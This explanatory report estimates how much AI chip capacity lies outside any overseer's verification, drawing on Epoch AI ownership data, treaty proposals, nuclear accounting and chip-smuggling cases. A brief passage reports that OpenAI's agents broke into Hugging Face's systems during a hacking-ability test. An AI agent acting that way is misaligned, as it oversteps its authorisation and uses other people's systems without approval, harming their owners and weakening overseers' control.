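# Measuring and Limiting AI Compute and Capabilities Outside Oversight

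## What unaccounted compute is and who holds it

Unaccounted compute is AI chip capacity, known or estimated to exist, whose location, holder or use no overseer has verified. An overseer is a regulator, a treaty body or any other party responsible for checking. Compute is the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models, and most of it sits in specialised chips that a few companies design and data centers run by the thousand. Governments have started to use compute to regulate AI. The United States restricts chip exports, the European Union attaches duties to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation, and several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would cap or license the largest training runs. These measures all depend on someone being able to establish where the chips are and what they are doing, which nobody outside the holder can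 do for part of the world's stock.

The amount is a remainder:

*unaccounted stock = chips produced − chips retired − chips whose location and use an overseer has verified*

Production figures are estimates, because chip companies do not consistently publish unit sales. The fullest public figures come from *AI Chip Sales*, a database that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from earnings reports, analysts' figures and press coverage. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, because it reasons that sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if no chip ever wore out. This is reasonable for a world total but less so for an estimate of unaccounted compute, because a scrapped chip that is still counted in the total looks the same as a missing one.

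Strictly speaking, the verified term is close to zero today, because no body has the authority to inspect AI chips worldwide. Instead, researchers use public documents to attribute chips to their probable owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce international AI agreements, cites Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips have an identifiable owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million went to Chinese buyers as a group and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

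That last step is a judgement, and a remainder of this kind is sensitive to errors in the data. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its ownership data because it had not subtracted the Nvidia chips of Oracle, a cloud company, from its category of "Other" owners. The error had inflated that category by the capacity of around a million Nvidia H100s, about as much as the whole stock that Koopmanschap and Barten suppose might be hidden.

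### Owner, location, user and use

A chip can be unaccounted for because the overseer does not know who owns it, where it is, who is using it, or what that user is doing with it. Arguments about "missing" compute often conflate these four cases.

By the figures above, a little over a fifth of the stock has no named corporate owner, and far more has no known address. Epoch AI estimates that its database of data centers covers 46% of the world's deployed AI capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from an earlier edition of the database, put the share at 15%. At least some of the location gap therefore reflects unfinished mapping by researchers, which is weak evidence of concealment. Outsiders can know that Google or Microsoft owns chips without knowing which buildings hold them.

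Knowing who owns chips also does little to identify who uses them, because so much capacity is rented. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both companies own very little of that hardware, which the ownership data credit to the cloud companies that rent it out. The same problem arises within a single company. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

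Use is the hardest of the four to establish. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving its products. Within research, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that the run that produces the released model uses a minority of the compute and follows a long series of experiments. So an overseer who knew the owner, the building and the tenant would still not know whether a given month of work had produced a new model. Developers' own publications help only a little. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform and noted, for instance, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's model documentation does not mention the Huawei chips that press reports say it trains on.

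A chip registry could account for some of this compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes one that would record each chip's ownership, transfers, location and declared purpose. It would not record tenants who rent chips unless it treated rentals as transfers, and the declared purpose could be false.

### Why overseers count chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the case for overseeing chips rather than data, algorithms or trained models, starting from the fact that chips are physical objects. Large clusters draw a great deal of power and occupy large buildings, so others can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and one party can report a chip's performance as a number that another can check. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are by contrast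 a file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and the developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights.

Few firms can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen plants worldwide able to make chips below 14 nanometres as of 2023. It compares a registry that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction with the accounting that inspectors apply to nuclear material. The comparison is limited because, as Al Ramiah and colleagues concede, factories produce millions of AI chips a year, and the chips are easy to carry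 and have many civilian and commercial uses.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer counting chips to counting data centers, partly because secret data centers may be hard to find and partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so no single site has to look large. Neither count covers a model that someone has already copied. The chip count also becomes less informative as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less hardware.

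### Units, and what a cluster can train

Training sets a model's weights, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in a computation, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs per second. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP. For inference, FLOP/s matters more because it limits how many copies of a model can run at once.

Chips differ in speed, so adding up their computing power requires a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), which divides a chip's 8-bit operations per second by those of an Nvidia H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second, in trillions, by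 the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Its TPP is nearly the same at 8 bits, because it performs roughly twice as many operations of half the length. Both measures use figures from the chip's specification sheet, and real performance can differ.

The choice of unit affects the figures already given. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts world capacity at around 20 million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million "chips" is so close that it is almost certainly in H100e too. Many newer chips have more computing power than one H100, so a missing million H100e could be far fewer than a million physical chips.

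From a cluster's size an overseer can work out what it could train:

*training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak rate per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time in seconds*

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that goes into useful training arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 H100s, each with a peak rate of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, performs 10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^18, useful operations per second. It reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 293 days. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would also reach 10^25 FLOP in about 293 days, so a smaller cluster can match a larger one's total by running longer. If anything, these times are too long, because major laboratories now widely train with 8-bit arithmetic, at which the H100's peak rate is about double.

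Small errors matter because a cluster of 10,000 H100s is about 0.05% of the world stock. A million unaccounted H100e would be enough for a hundred such clusters.

The European Commission (2025) includes a hardware-based estimate of this kind in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the alternative, which calculates the operations from the model's architecture and needs facts that the developer holds. An outsider who has only counted chips must use the hardware-based method and guess the chips' utilisation and how long they ran.

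Limits on FLOP and limits on FLOP/s also constrain training differently. A treaty draft by Miotti and colleagues, included in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, would forbid training above 10^27 FLOP and capacity above 10^19 FLOP/s. If the capacity limit refers to peak 16-bit operations, it corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, which would need eight years at 40% utilisation to reach 10^27 FLOP.

### Weakly supervised actors

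The most discussed group is developers, mostly Chinese, that export controls bar from buying advanced chips. Epoch AI records their official purchases in one category and its estimate of smuggled Nvidia chips in another, but neither includes capacity they rent from clouds abroad. An overseer may know who owns those rented chips and which building houses them without knowing who is using them.

Cloud resellers make that easier without necessarily intending to. Besides the largest cloud companies, there are at least dozens of "neoclouds", younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, had 850 MW of active data center capacity, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers, so two contracts separate the chip's owner from its user. The usual remedy is a know-your-customer check, which requires the provider to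 identify the customer and the customer's owners. Only two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed include one for compute providers.

The weak supervision of small developers is deliberate. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but makes no such presumption below that threshold (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise confines its verification scheme to the use of thousands of chips over several months, to avoid intruding on smaller work. Scher and Thiergart, however, think that sites of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run, and that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly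 small data centers.

Scher and Thiergart treat well-resourced states as the main threat to any agreement, since a government can direct the agencies that would otherwise report a violation. Commercial data do not isolate state projects well. Around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 came from what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning investment that governments outside the United States support or facilitate, but companies appear to own most of those chips.

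There is much less evidence about criminal groups. Epoch AI's ownership categories don't include them, and could hardly do so, because capacity that a group steals or rents under a false name is still recorded as its lawful owner's. A group that runs an open-weight model also needs far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it.

AI agents that exceed their authorisation own no compute, but they can use other people's in ways nobody approved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Even a perfect register of OpenAI's chips would not have revealed the break-in, which a headline in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* called accidental.

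### Three tasks for an overseer

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be inside a control regime, meaning monitored facilities where inspectors can see what the chips do. They derive three tasks from it. The overseer must bring every new chip above the agreed threshold into the regime, find the existing chips outside it, and prevent misuse of the chips within it. The tasks depend on one another. For example, the overseer has to search for hidden chips only once, at the start, unless new chips keep escaping the regime.

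The paper predicts that the search for hidden sites will fail first as the threshold falls. Tracking chips from the factory and monitoring them inside a facility both deal with chips known to exist, so they hold up fairly well, while hidden sites become hard to tell from ordinary buildings below roughly 10,000 H100e. The paper's case for tracking and monitoring relies on drastic fallbacks, halting chip production or cutting power to a whole facility, and sets aside the legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles to either. It also leaves out consumer graphics chips. The ranking is still persuasive, but the treaty drafts do not reflect it. By the paper's count, two of the eight, including the registry plan of Al Ramiah and colleagues, contain no measure for finding hidden capacity.

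Any regime that began now would have to deal with the chips already sold. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest a census of these chips, based on chip makers' records and any government registers. They do not expect it to find every chip, but they hope it would reduce unaccounted compute to a level comparable to marginal sources such as consumer chips. Finding the remaining accelerators would then be of little benefit to an overseer. Nobody has yet attempted such a census.

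## Counting the world's AI chips from production and sales records

Chip companies seldom publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each supplier sold by dividing its revenue by the price of its chips. It then assigns those chips to the companies that probably bought them. Errors in both steps carry over into any estimate of unaccounted compute.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, which Epoch AI estimates accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, has the fullest records. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates chip sales from the revenue Nvidia reports for data center computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the financial year to January 2025. It subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives have told investors about each product, and divides each model's revenue by its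 estimated price. For the H100 and H200 (the Hopper generation), it assumes a 2024 price of $25,000 to $32,000.

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. In Epoch AI's model, Hopper chips account for about $126 billion of revenue, which is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is about 15% below Huang's, and a Blackwell is rated at roughly 2.5 times the speed of an H100. On Huang's rounded numbers, the model was therefore short by about 0.8 million H100e overall, even though Nvidia is the supplier Epoch AI knows best.

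Estimates for the other suppliers involve more guesswork. Google designs its own chips (TPUs) and buys them from Broadcom, which earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. About 65% of that came from custom AI chips, and Epoch AI attributes roughly 90% of the custom-chip revenue to Google. The price Google pays per chip isn't public, so Epoch AI estimates each TPU's manufacturing cost and adds a profit margin for Broadcom. It estimates that a TPUv7 costs around $5,000 to make and sells for about $12,000. One research firm estimated a price of $8,000, which would imply 50% more chips for the same revenue.

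For Amazon, the main evidence is a single statement that it had 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips in place by early February 2026. For China's Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside estimates, which vary widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. Epoch AI favors SemiAnalysis's estimate because its analysis is more detailed, and arrives at 530,000 H100e. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, does report unit sales (117,436 in 2025, including some minor products), but its main chip counts as only about a quarter of an H100.

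Together these estimates give roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, more than half of them in 2025. The stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate it would have more than doubled again by autumn 2026, so the ownership figures below describe a much smaller stock than an overseer would face now.

### From chips to owners

Nvidia tells investors that around half of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, the "hyperscalers" that run the largest data center fleets: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data center products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue at the time, and Microsoft presumably bought no gaming chips, so its share of data center revenue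 comes to about 21%.

Most of the analysts' figures date from 2024, so Epoch AI compares them with what the companies have since spent on buildings and equipment. Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, even though the company was building AI data centers faster than ever. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

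A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the largest customers pay 5% to 10% less. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* their discount, then

*hyperscalers' chips per dollar ÷ average chips per dollar = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)*

With *h* at one half, the hyperscalers get 3% to 6% more chips than their spending suggests, and Epoch AI raises their totals accordingly.

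The figures for the neocloud CoreWeave and for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, start from equipment already running. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch AI worked out the power each chip needs from that year's additions, then used CoreWeave's later power figures to estimate how many chips it had added. The result, including chips awaiting installation, is about 852,000 H100e. Renting out the installed chips at market prices would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. The estimated capacity of xAI's two large sites near Memphis gives about 550,000 H100e.

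Epoch AI counts Chinese buyers only as a group. It attributes to that group all of Huawei's chips and the weaker chips, such as the H20, that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules.

Epoch AI runs each calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the middle result, with a range that contains 90% of the results. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the most computing power, around 5 million H100e, or about a quarter of the world total. Google's TPUs supply almost 4 million of that, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. That range alone is wider than the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten suppose might be unaccounted for.

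### The ledger of 20.2 million

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a ledger that traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million "chips" to an owner. The ledger comes from this ownership data, and its figures match the data only if the unit is H100e. Epoch AI puts the five hyperscalers' combined share of computing capacity at 71% at the end of 2025. Taking 71% of 20.2 million and adding the capacity of CoreWeave and xAI gives 15.7 million.

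| Owner | Million H100e, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.3 | Supplier accounts, analysts' estimates, capital spending |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | Its own chip and power disclosures |
| xAI | 0.55 | Estimated capacity of its data centers |
| Chinese buyers (official sales) | 1.12 | Sales of chips for the Chinese market, estimates of Huawei's output |
| Other | 3.36 | Remainder |
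| Total | 20.2 | |

The Chinese row confirms that the table counts H100 equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI cites estimates that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 and that Huawei made about 1.25 million AI chips over 2024 and 2025. China's official purchases therefore exceed 2 million physical chips, and the total falls to 1.12 million only after conversion, because most of those chips are much slower than an H100.

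Koopmanschap and Barten suppose that about a million H100e are unaccounted for. To get the number that low, researchers would have to trace 3.5 million of the remaining 4.5 million H100e, which the paper does not attempt. Some of these chips are easy to trace. Tesla, for instance, told investors that it had 120,000 H100e in September 2025. Neoclouds probably own much of the rest, but CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is true of their chips, those 15 companies together own less than 0.85 million H100e, about a quarter of the "Other" row. The remaining owners would be numerous and small, and many would be private companies that publish no accounts.

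The size of the "Other" row also depends on how accurately Epoch AI has estimated the hyperscalers' purchases. By its count, Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. If the hyperscalers' share were five percentage points lower than Epoch AI thinks, another 650,000 H100e would move into "Other", though no chips had changed hands. And if an overseer wanted the name of each owner, the Chinese row alone would contain over a million H100e whose owners are not named. The estimate of a million may well be right to within a factor of two or three, but little in the ledger supports it over half a million or two million.

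### What nuclear accountancy can detect

Nuclear inspectors have long worked with a similar subtraction. At a plant that handles plutonium or enriched uranium, they draw up a balance for a set period:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock*

If nobody has taken anything and every measurement is perfect, the difference is zero. In practice it never is, because scales and chemical samples have errors and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors therefore check whether the difference is larger than measurement error could explain.

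This test is demanding at a large plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, with a standard error of 1% in its balance, will see differences of around 80 kg in an ordinary year. The annual balance could not reveal the loss of even several bombs' worth, so inspectors also use cameras and seals and draw up balances more often.

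The standard error of a balance determines the smallest loss it can reliably detect. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of cases, they must set the alarm threshold 1.65 standard errors above zero. To be caught 95% of the time, a real loss must be another 1.65 standard errors above that threshold, or 3.3 standard errors in total.

For AI chips, a 10% error on a stock of 20 million H100e is 2 million, twice the supposed gap. If 10% is the edge of a 90% range, the standard error is about 1.2 million, and the smallest loss an overseer could reliably detect is about 4 million, nearly all of the untraced remainder. To detect a loss of one million as reliably, the overseer would need to know the total to within 2.5%.

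The ten per cent figure is an assumption, and probably a generous one. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 new assumptions about Google's production raised the estimated computing capacity of its TPUs by 36%. A revision of that proportion would account for about 1 million of the present estimate of almost 4 million H100e. In March, Amazon's disclosure cut the estimate for Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, a reduction of roughly 0.7 million H100e. Errors for different suppliers will partly cancel, so the total should be more reliable than the individual estimates, but each of these revisions was about as large as the gap in question.

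The ledger has no independent count of the chips owners hold, so a better production count would not be enough. At a nuclear plant, inspectors measure the material physically present and compare it with the books. Epoch AI calculates most owners' holdings as shares of the same sales total, so comparing holdings with sales cannot reveal missing chips. If 100,000 chips vanished from a hyperscaler's warehouse, the ledger would still list them as the hyperscaler's. The CoreWeave and xAI figures come closer to a physical count, but they cover only 7% of the stock and rely partly on what the companies disclose.

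### Where a smuggled chip appears

Because of the same weakness, smuggled chips can be counted as traced rather than among the 4.5 million. Suppose a small cloud company in Asia buys 10,000 chips from a server manufacturer and secretly sends them to China. Nvidia has recorded the sale, so the chips are in the world total. If nobody has studied the cloud company, the chips are in the "Other" row. Once a researcher finds the purchase in the company's accounts, the chips move to the traced column under the company's name, and the unexplained remainder shrinks by 10,000 even though the chips are still in China.

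The tracing that Koopmanschap and Barten recommend could therefore reduce the remainder to zero without finding any smuggled chips. Millions of chips can also lack a named owner without anyone having broken a rule. Epoch AI separately estimates roughly 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025, assuming that none passed through the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. The world total already includes these chips, so adding them to China's total requires subtracting them from another row.

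Koopmanschap and Barten also use their figure of one million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is cautious in one respect, because a single cluster is unlikely to contain every untraced chip in the world. But a hidden cluster could also contain chips that the ledger lists under a known buyer, or chips of a type that Epoch AI does not count, and the bound excludes both.

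### Checks on China's total

A better test would be an estimate that does not start from chip sales, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, has published one for China. Its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total from the work that Chinese AI systems do. It calculates that chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, video generation and surveillance together need 237,000 H100e running around the clock. It assumes that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, which raises the figure to 431,000. Training adds another 128,000. To estimate training, the article takes the chip-hours that the developer DeepSeek disclosed for one of its models, adds half for suspected under-reporting, and extends the result to other laboratories. After rounding, the sum is about 558,000 H100e, which the article treats as the minimum China could have.

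To estimate from that figure how many chips China has bought in total, the article assumes that only 20% of them are working at any moment, because many are in transit, awaiting installation or idle between training runs. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.8 million H100e. Assuming 30% would give 1.9 million, and assuming 10% would give 5.6 million.

A colleague of the article's author, Aqib Zakaria, had counted about 2.7 million H100e from shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented Western cloud capacity. The two did not compare numbers until both had finished, but the match is weak evidence because the demand estimate's range is so wide that almost any plausible count would have agreed with it.

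The demand estimate also appears to count idle time twice. The article defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips working at a given moment, but applies it to the 558,000, which already includes idle chips. The number working would be the 237,000 serving users plus a year-round average of about 34,000 in training. Dividing their sum by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million H100e, with a range of 0.9 to 2.7 million. This is closer to Epoch AI's 1.12 million, which leaves out smuggled chips and rented capacity.

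A further problem with converting Chinese demand into H100e is that an H20 performs about a seventh as many operations per second as an H100, but its fast memory lets it answer some kinds of request about as well. China could therefore serve more users than its total in H100e would indicate, and an estimate based on users served would be higher than a count of chips even if both were correct.

Chinese government and company announcements are of limited use for counting chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that they often omit the type and number of chips and give a performance figure without the bit length of the operations. The missing bit length alone can change the implied number of chips by a factor of two. Some announcements also combine several sites into one total.

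Pilz and colleagues took the opposite approach and searched for individual systems. They recorded about 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements, published rankings and records of notable models, and estimated that these represent 10% to 20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025. They calculated that share by comparing their dataset with public estimates of chip production and of companies' holdings, so it is not an independent check on those estimates. The dataset does show how few of their chips owners announce. It contains 20% to 37% of the H100s that Nvidia had made, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the Nvidia chips made for China. Nvidia's customers often publicise their purchases, whereas Google has little reason to describe machines it uses itself.

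China accounts for 15% of the performance in this dataset, compared with just over 5% in Epoch AI's ownership data. The difference is partly due to timing, since China's share has been falling, and partly due to the missing TPUs, which make the American total too small. Pilz and colleagues also compared their Chinese systems with a national total from the market research firm IDC, and again found that they covered 10% to 20% of it. That is hard to reconcile with their dataset, which includes almost none of the chips that Nvidia sold in China or that analysts attribute to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent. Either the Chinese systems they recorded mostly use other chips, or IDC's total is too low.

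### What the counts leave out

Epoch AI tracks six families of AI chips and believes that all others make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, because the memory and packaging that AI chips need are in limited supply and any larger producer would probably have attracted attention. Ten per cent of the stock is still about 2 million H100e, which would be missing from the remainder because it was never counted in the total. The untracked chips include hundreds of thousands that Meta designed and deployed, though most are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. They also include Microsoft's own design, deployed in undisclosed numbers, and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, which work quite differently from Nvidia's. Epoch AI also leaves out consumer graphics cards.

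The ledger also leaves out unsold chips. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025. Chips it has sold may spend weeks or months with a server manufacturer, or waiting for a building with enough power, but they are already listed in the ledger under their eventual owner.

The H100e is a poor guide to the usable capacity of unusual chip designs, even when the number of chips is known. Rated speed leaves out memory and software, which also affect how much useful work a chip does. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment that AMD's MI300X is less useful than the H100 for large training runs despite its higher rated speed. A country with many unfamiliar chips could have considerably more or less usable capacity than its H100e total suggests.

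Epoch AI's estimates of who uses the chips cover much less of the world's stock than its estimates of who owns them. The five American developers it covers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 30% of the stock. The other 14 million or so served advertising and recommendation systems, the cloud companies' other customers, Chinese developers and everyone else. No comparable public estimates show how much each of these groups used.

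The reliability of the user estimates depends heavily on what a developer discloses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its figure for OpenAI on the company's statement that it used 1.9 GW of computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 1.74 million H100e by assuming that OpenAI rents the same mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

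Anthropic has made no such disclosure. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic has 1.19 million H100e, with a range from 0.84 million to 1.72 million. The estimate is based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a direct competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's power, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing during 2025. Rapid growth late in the year or cheaper chips could explain the difference.

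A chip's user can also be unclear. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own chips, and this capacity may be as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI excludes it from OpenAI's total because OpenAI did not pay for the chips and probably did not control them. Epoch AI includes the corresponding capacity for Anthropic's models in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it.

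## Estimating smuggled chips from court cases and market reports

Since sales records show only a chip's first buyer, estimates of smuggling rely on indictments, guilty pleas and journalists' reports of chips on sale in Chinese markets. The most detailed is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world's stock and, if correct, roughly a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is generally legal.

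Epoch AI bases its figure on separate estimates of two flows. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain outside China (diversion), and someone then has to supply it to a user inside China (resale). Both estimates cover the same chips, so they should roughly agree.

### The cases behind the diversion estimate

Epoch AI compiled twelve diversion cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists allege that chips went to China or disappeared. It left out attempts it knew had failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and two of them account for about 90% of the computing power.

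The largest figure comes from an indictment that federal prosecutors unsealed in March 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, two senior staff of an American server manufacturer and an outside broker directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and large quantities then went to China without a licence. Press reports identify the manufacturer as Supermicro, a Californian company that is not a defendant.

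Prosecutors quantified only part of the flow to China, at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. The indictment alleges that "most" of the servers went there, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did. With its assumed mix of chips, the full $2.5 billion comes to 141,000 H100e, and $510 million to about 29,000. The accused allegedly presented thousands of non-working replica servers at inspections by the manufacturer and the Commerce Department, so counting boxes in a warehouse would evidently not have exposed the scheme. Surveillance cameras recorded some of the preparations.

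One of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave November 2 as the date of Liaw's trial and described the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, as a fugitive. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, an explainer from November 26, still describes only the charges. Sun's plea does not settle whether Liaw is guilty, and the press accounts of the plea don't give a number of chips.

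The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. Journalists reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI bases its estimate on the difference of 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100e. The gap could have innocent explanations, such as chips still in storage or at a site that Nvidia missed, so Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 reached China.

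American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The case began when the Commerce Department's monitoring systems picked up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarised in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected its premises with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but it has not announced any charges.

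The case became political in November 2026, when news outlets reported an alleged affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, whom American officials suspect of spying for China. China calls the spying accusation groundless, and no court has ruled on it. Jensen Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23. The same day, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. They now need a licence for American exports, and Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) describes a "presumption of denial" for applications. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The listing reflects a judgement about risk, not a finding that the company diverted chips, so it gives little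 reason to narrow Epoch AI's range.

Megaspeed could also buy the chips legally. Companies in Singapore did not need a licence to import them until a new rule in November 2026. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Megaspeed rented much of its equipment to the Chinese company Alibaba. Renting it out would not in itself be smuggling if the equipment stayed outside China.

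Operation Gatekeeper, a Justice Department investigation, has produced a conviction but involves far fewer chips. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling, in what a federal prosecutor called the first conviction of its kind. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reported that sentencing was due on February 18, 2026. Hsu bought or tried to buy $160 million worth of chips, but prosecutors believe that only about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that probably arrived, according to the plea agreement. At about $28,000 each, these would be worth about $50 million, which matches the prosecutors' figure.

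Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) explains that two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, faced charges in the same operation. An undercover agent had watched workers relabel chips at a New Jersey warehouse, and federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Estimates of how many chips reached China should exclude seized chips, since those never arrived.

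| Case | Alleged H100e | Share Epoch AI assumes reached China | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
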